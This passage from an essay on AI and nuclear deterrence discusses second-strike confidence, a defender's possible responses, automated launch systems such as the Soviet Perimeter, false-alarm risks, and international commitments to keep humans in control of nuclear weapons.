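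A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that AI could also make A less afraid of retaliation, because A could disperse its AI systems and restore any it lost from copies. The author replies that this depends on what A's leaders value, and that a government which cares about its citizens is easier to threaten. Suppose A's leaders cared so little about their cities that they judged the damage to be only ten times as great as the prize, instead of a thousand times. Even if A lost nothing by waiting, the chance of retaliation needed to deter it would rise from about 0.1 to 9 per cent, and the president's doubts about his AI would no longer be enough to deter him.

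### What a frightened defender might do

B can't see how much A trusts its plan, so it may prepare for the worst. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI that could reliably find submarines might make a state less confident that it could retaliate. Pimpale expects such fears to change policy before A has built anything. B might enlarge its arsenal, plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, or try to destroy the satellites, chip factories and AI projects it feared.

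Some precautions would protect B's weapons but make an accident more likely. Winter-Levy mentions driving mobile launchers faster, sending fewer radio signals, and letting lower-ranking officers order a launch. If B thought its weapons would soon be useless, it might also fire them first in a crisis, which would bring back Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

B could also hand part of the decision to a machine. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to do this. In most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would give local commanders the authority to launch and send up rockets to broadcast the order. Horowitz notes that researchers disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. In 2022 North Korea announced that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, "a nuclear strike shall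 be launched automatically and immediately".

An automatic system would retaliate even if the command link were severed or the leader were afraid to give the order. In the earlier example, where A could destroy 90 per cent of twenty missiles on average, those two problems reduced the chance of retaliation from 56 to 14 per cent. A perfect automatic system would restore it to 56 per cent. But if the system had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of firing by mistake, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war over thirty years. A would know this, and the risk would make waiting more dangerous for A.

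False alarms are dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. An AI system might do better than the computers of the time, but it would have to learn from simulated attacks because there have been almost no real ones. An officer who relied on it might also be less willing than Petrov to overrule it. Horowitz acknowledges that AI could make war less likely if it detected launches sooner and gave leaders more time to think.

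Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to automate its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. The United States has decided to keep a crew aboard its new B-21 bomber, while Russia is working on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. He expects vulnerable powers such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted to automate, and autocrats in particular, because they may not trust their soldiers to obey a launch order. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* similarly discusses why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

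Horowitz admits there is not yet enough evidence to test such claims. Russia is also a difficult example because it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. He attributes its interest in uncrewed weapons to its weak conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but without a separate measure of how confident Russia's leaders are, it is easy to infer their fears from their weapons and then use those fears to explain the weapons.

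A confident state might also automate its forces to make its threats more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment in which British members of parliament and the general public read about a Russian invasion of Estonia. In the scenario, Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. Participants found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when an automated system would carry it out. Survey participants may be braver or more timid than a cabinet in a real crisis, but the result suggests that automation could help an aggressor as well as a state that fears a first strike.

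For now, governments seem to be moving slowly. Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon is giving AI a lower priority in nuclear operations than in planning and intelligence. In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz would like more countries to make such promises, but he expects those least sure they could retaliate to be the least willing. A leading AI power could make them more willing by not giving them new reasons to worry. Lalwani advises governments to be careful about claiming that they must be the first to build a "wonder weapon", since a nuclear-armed rival may believe them.
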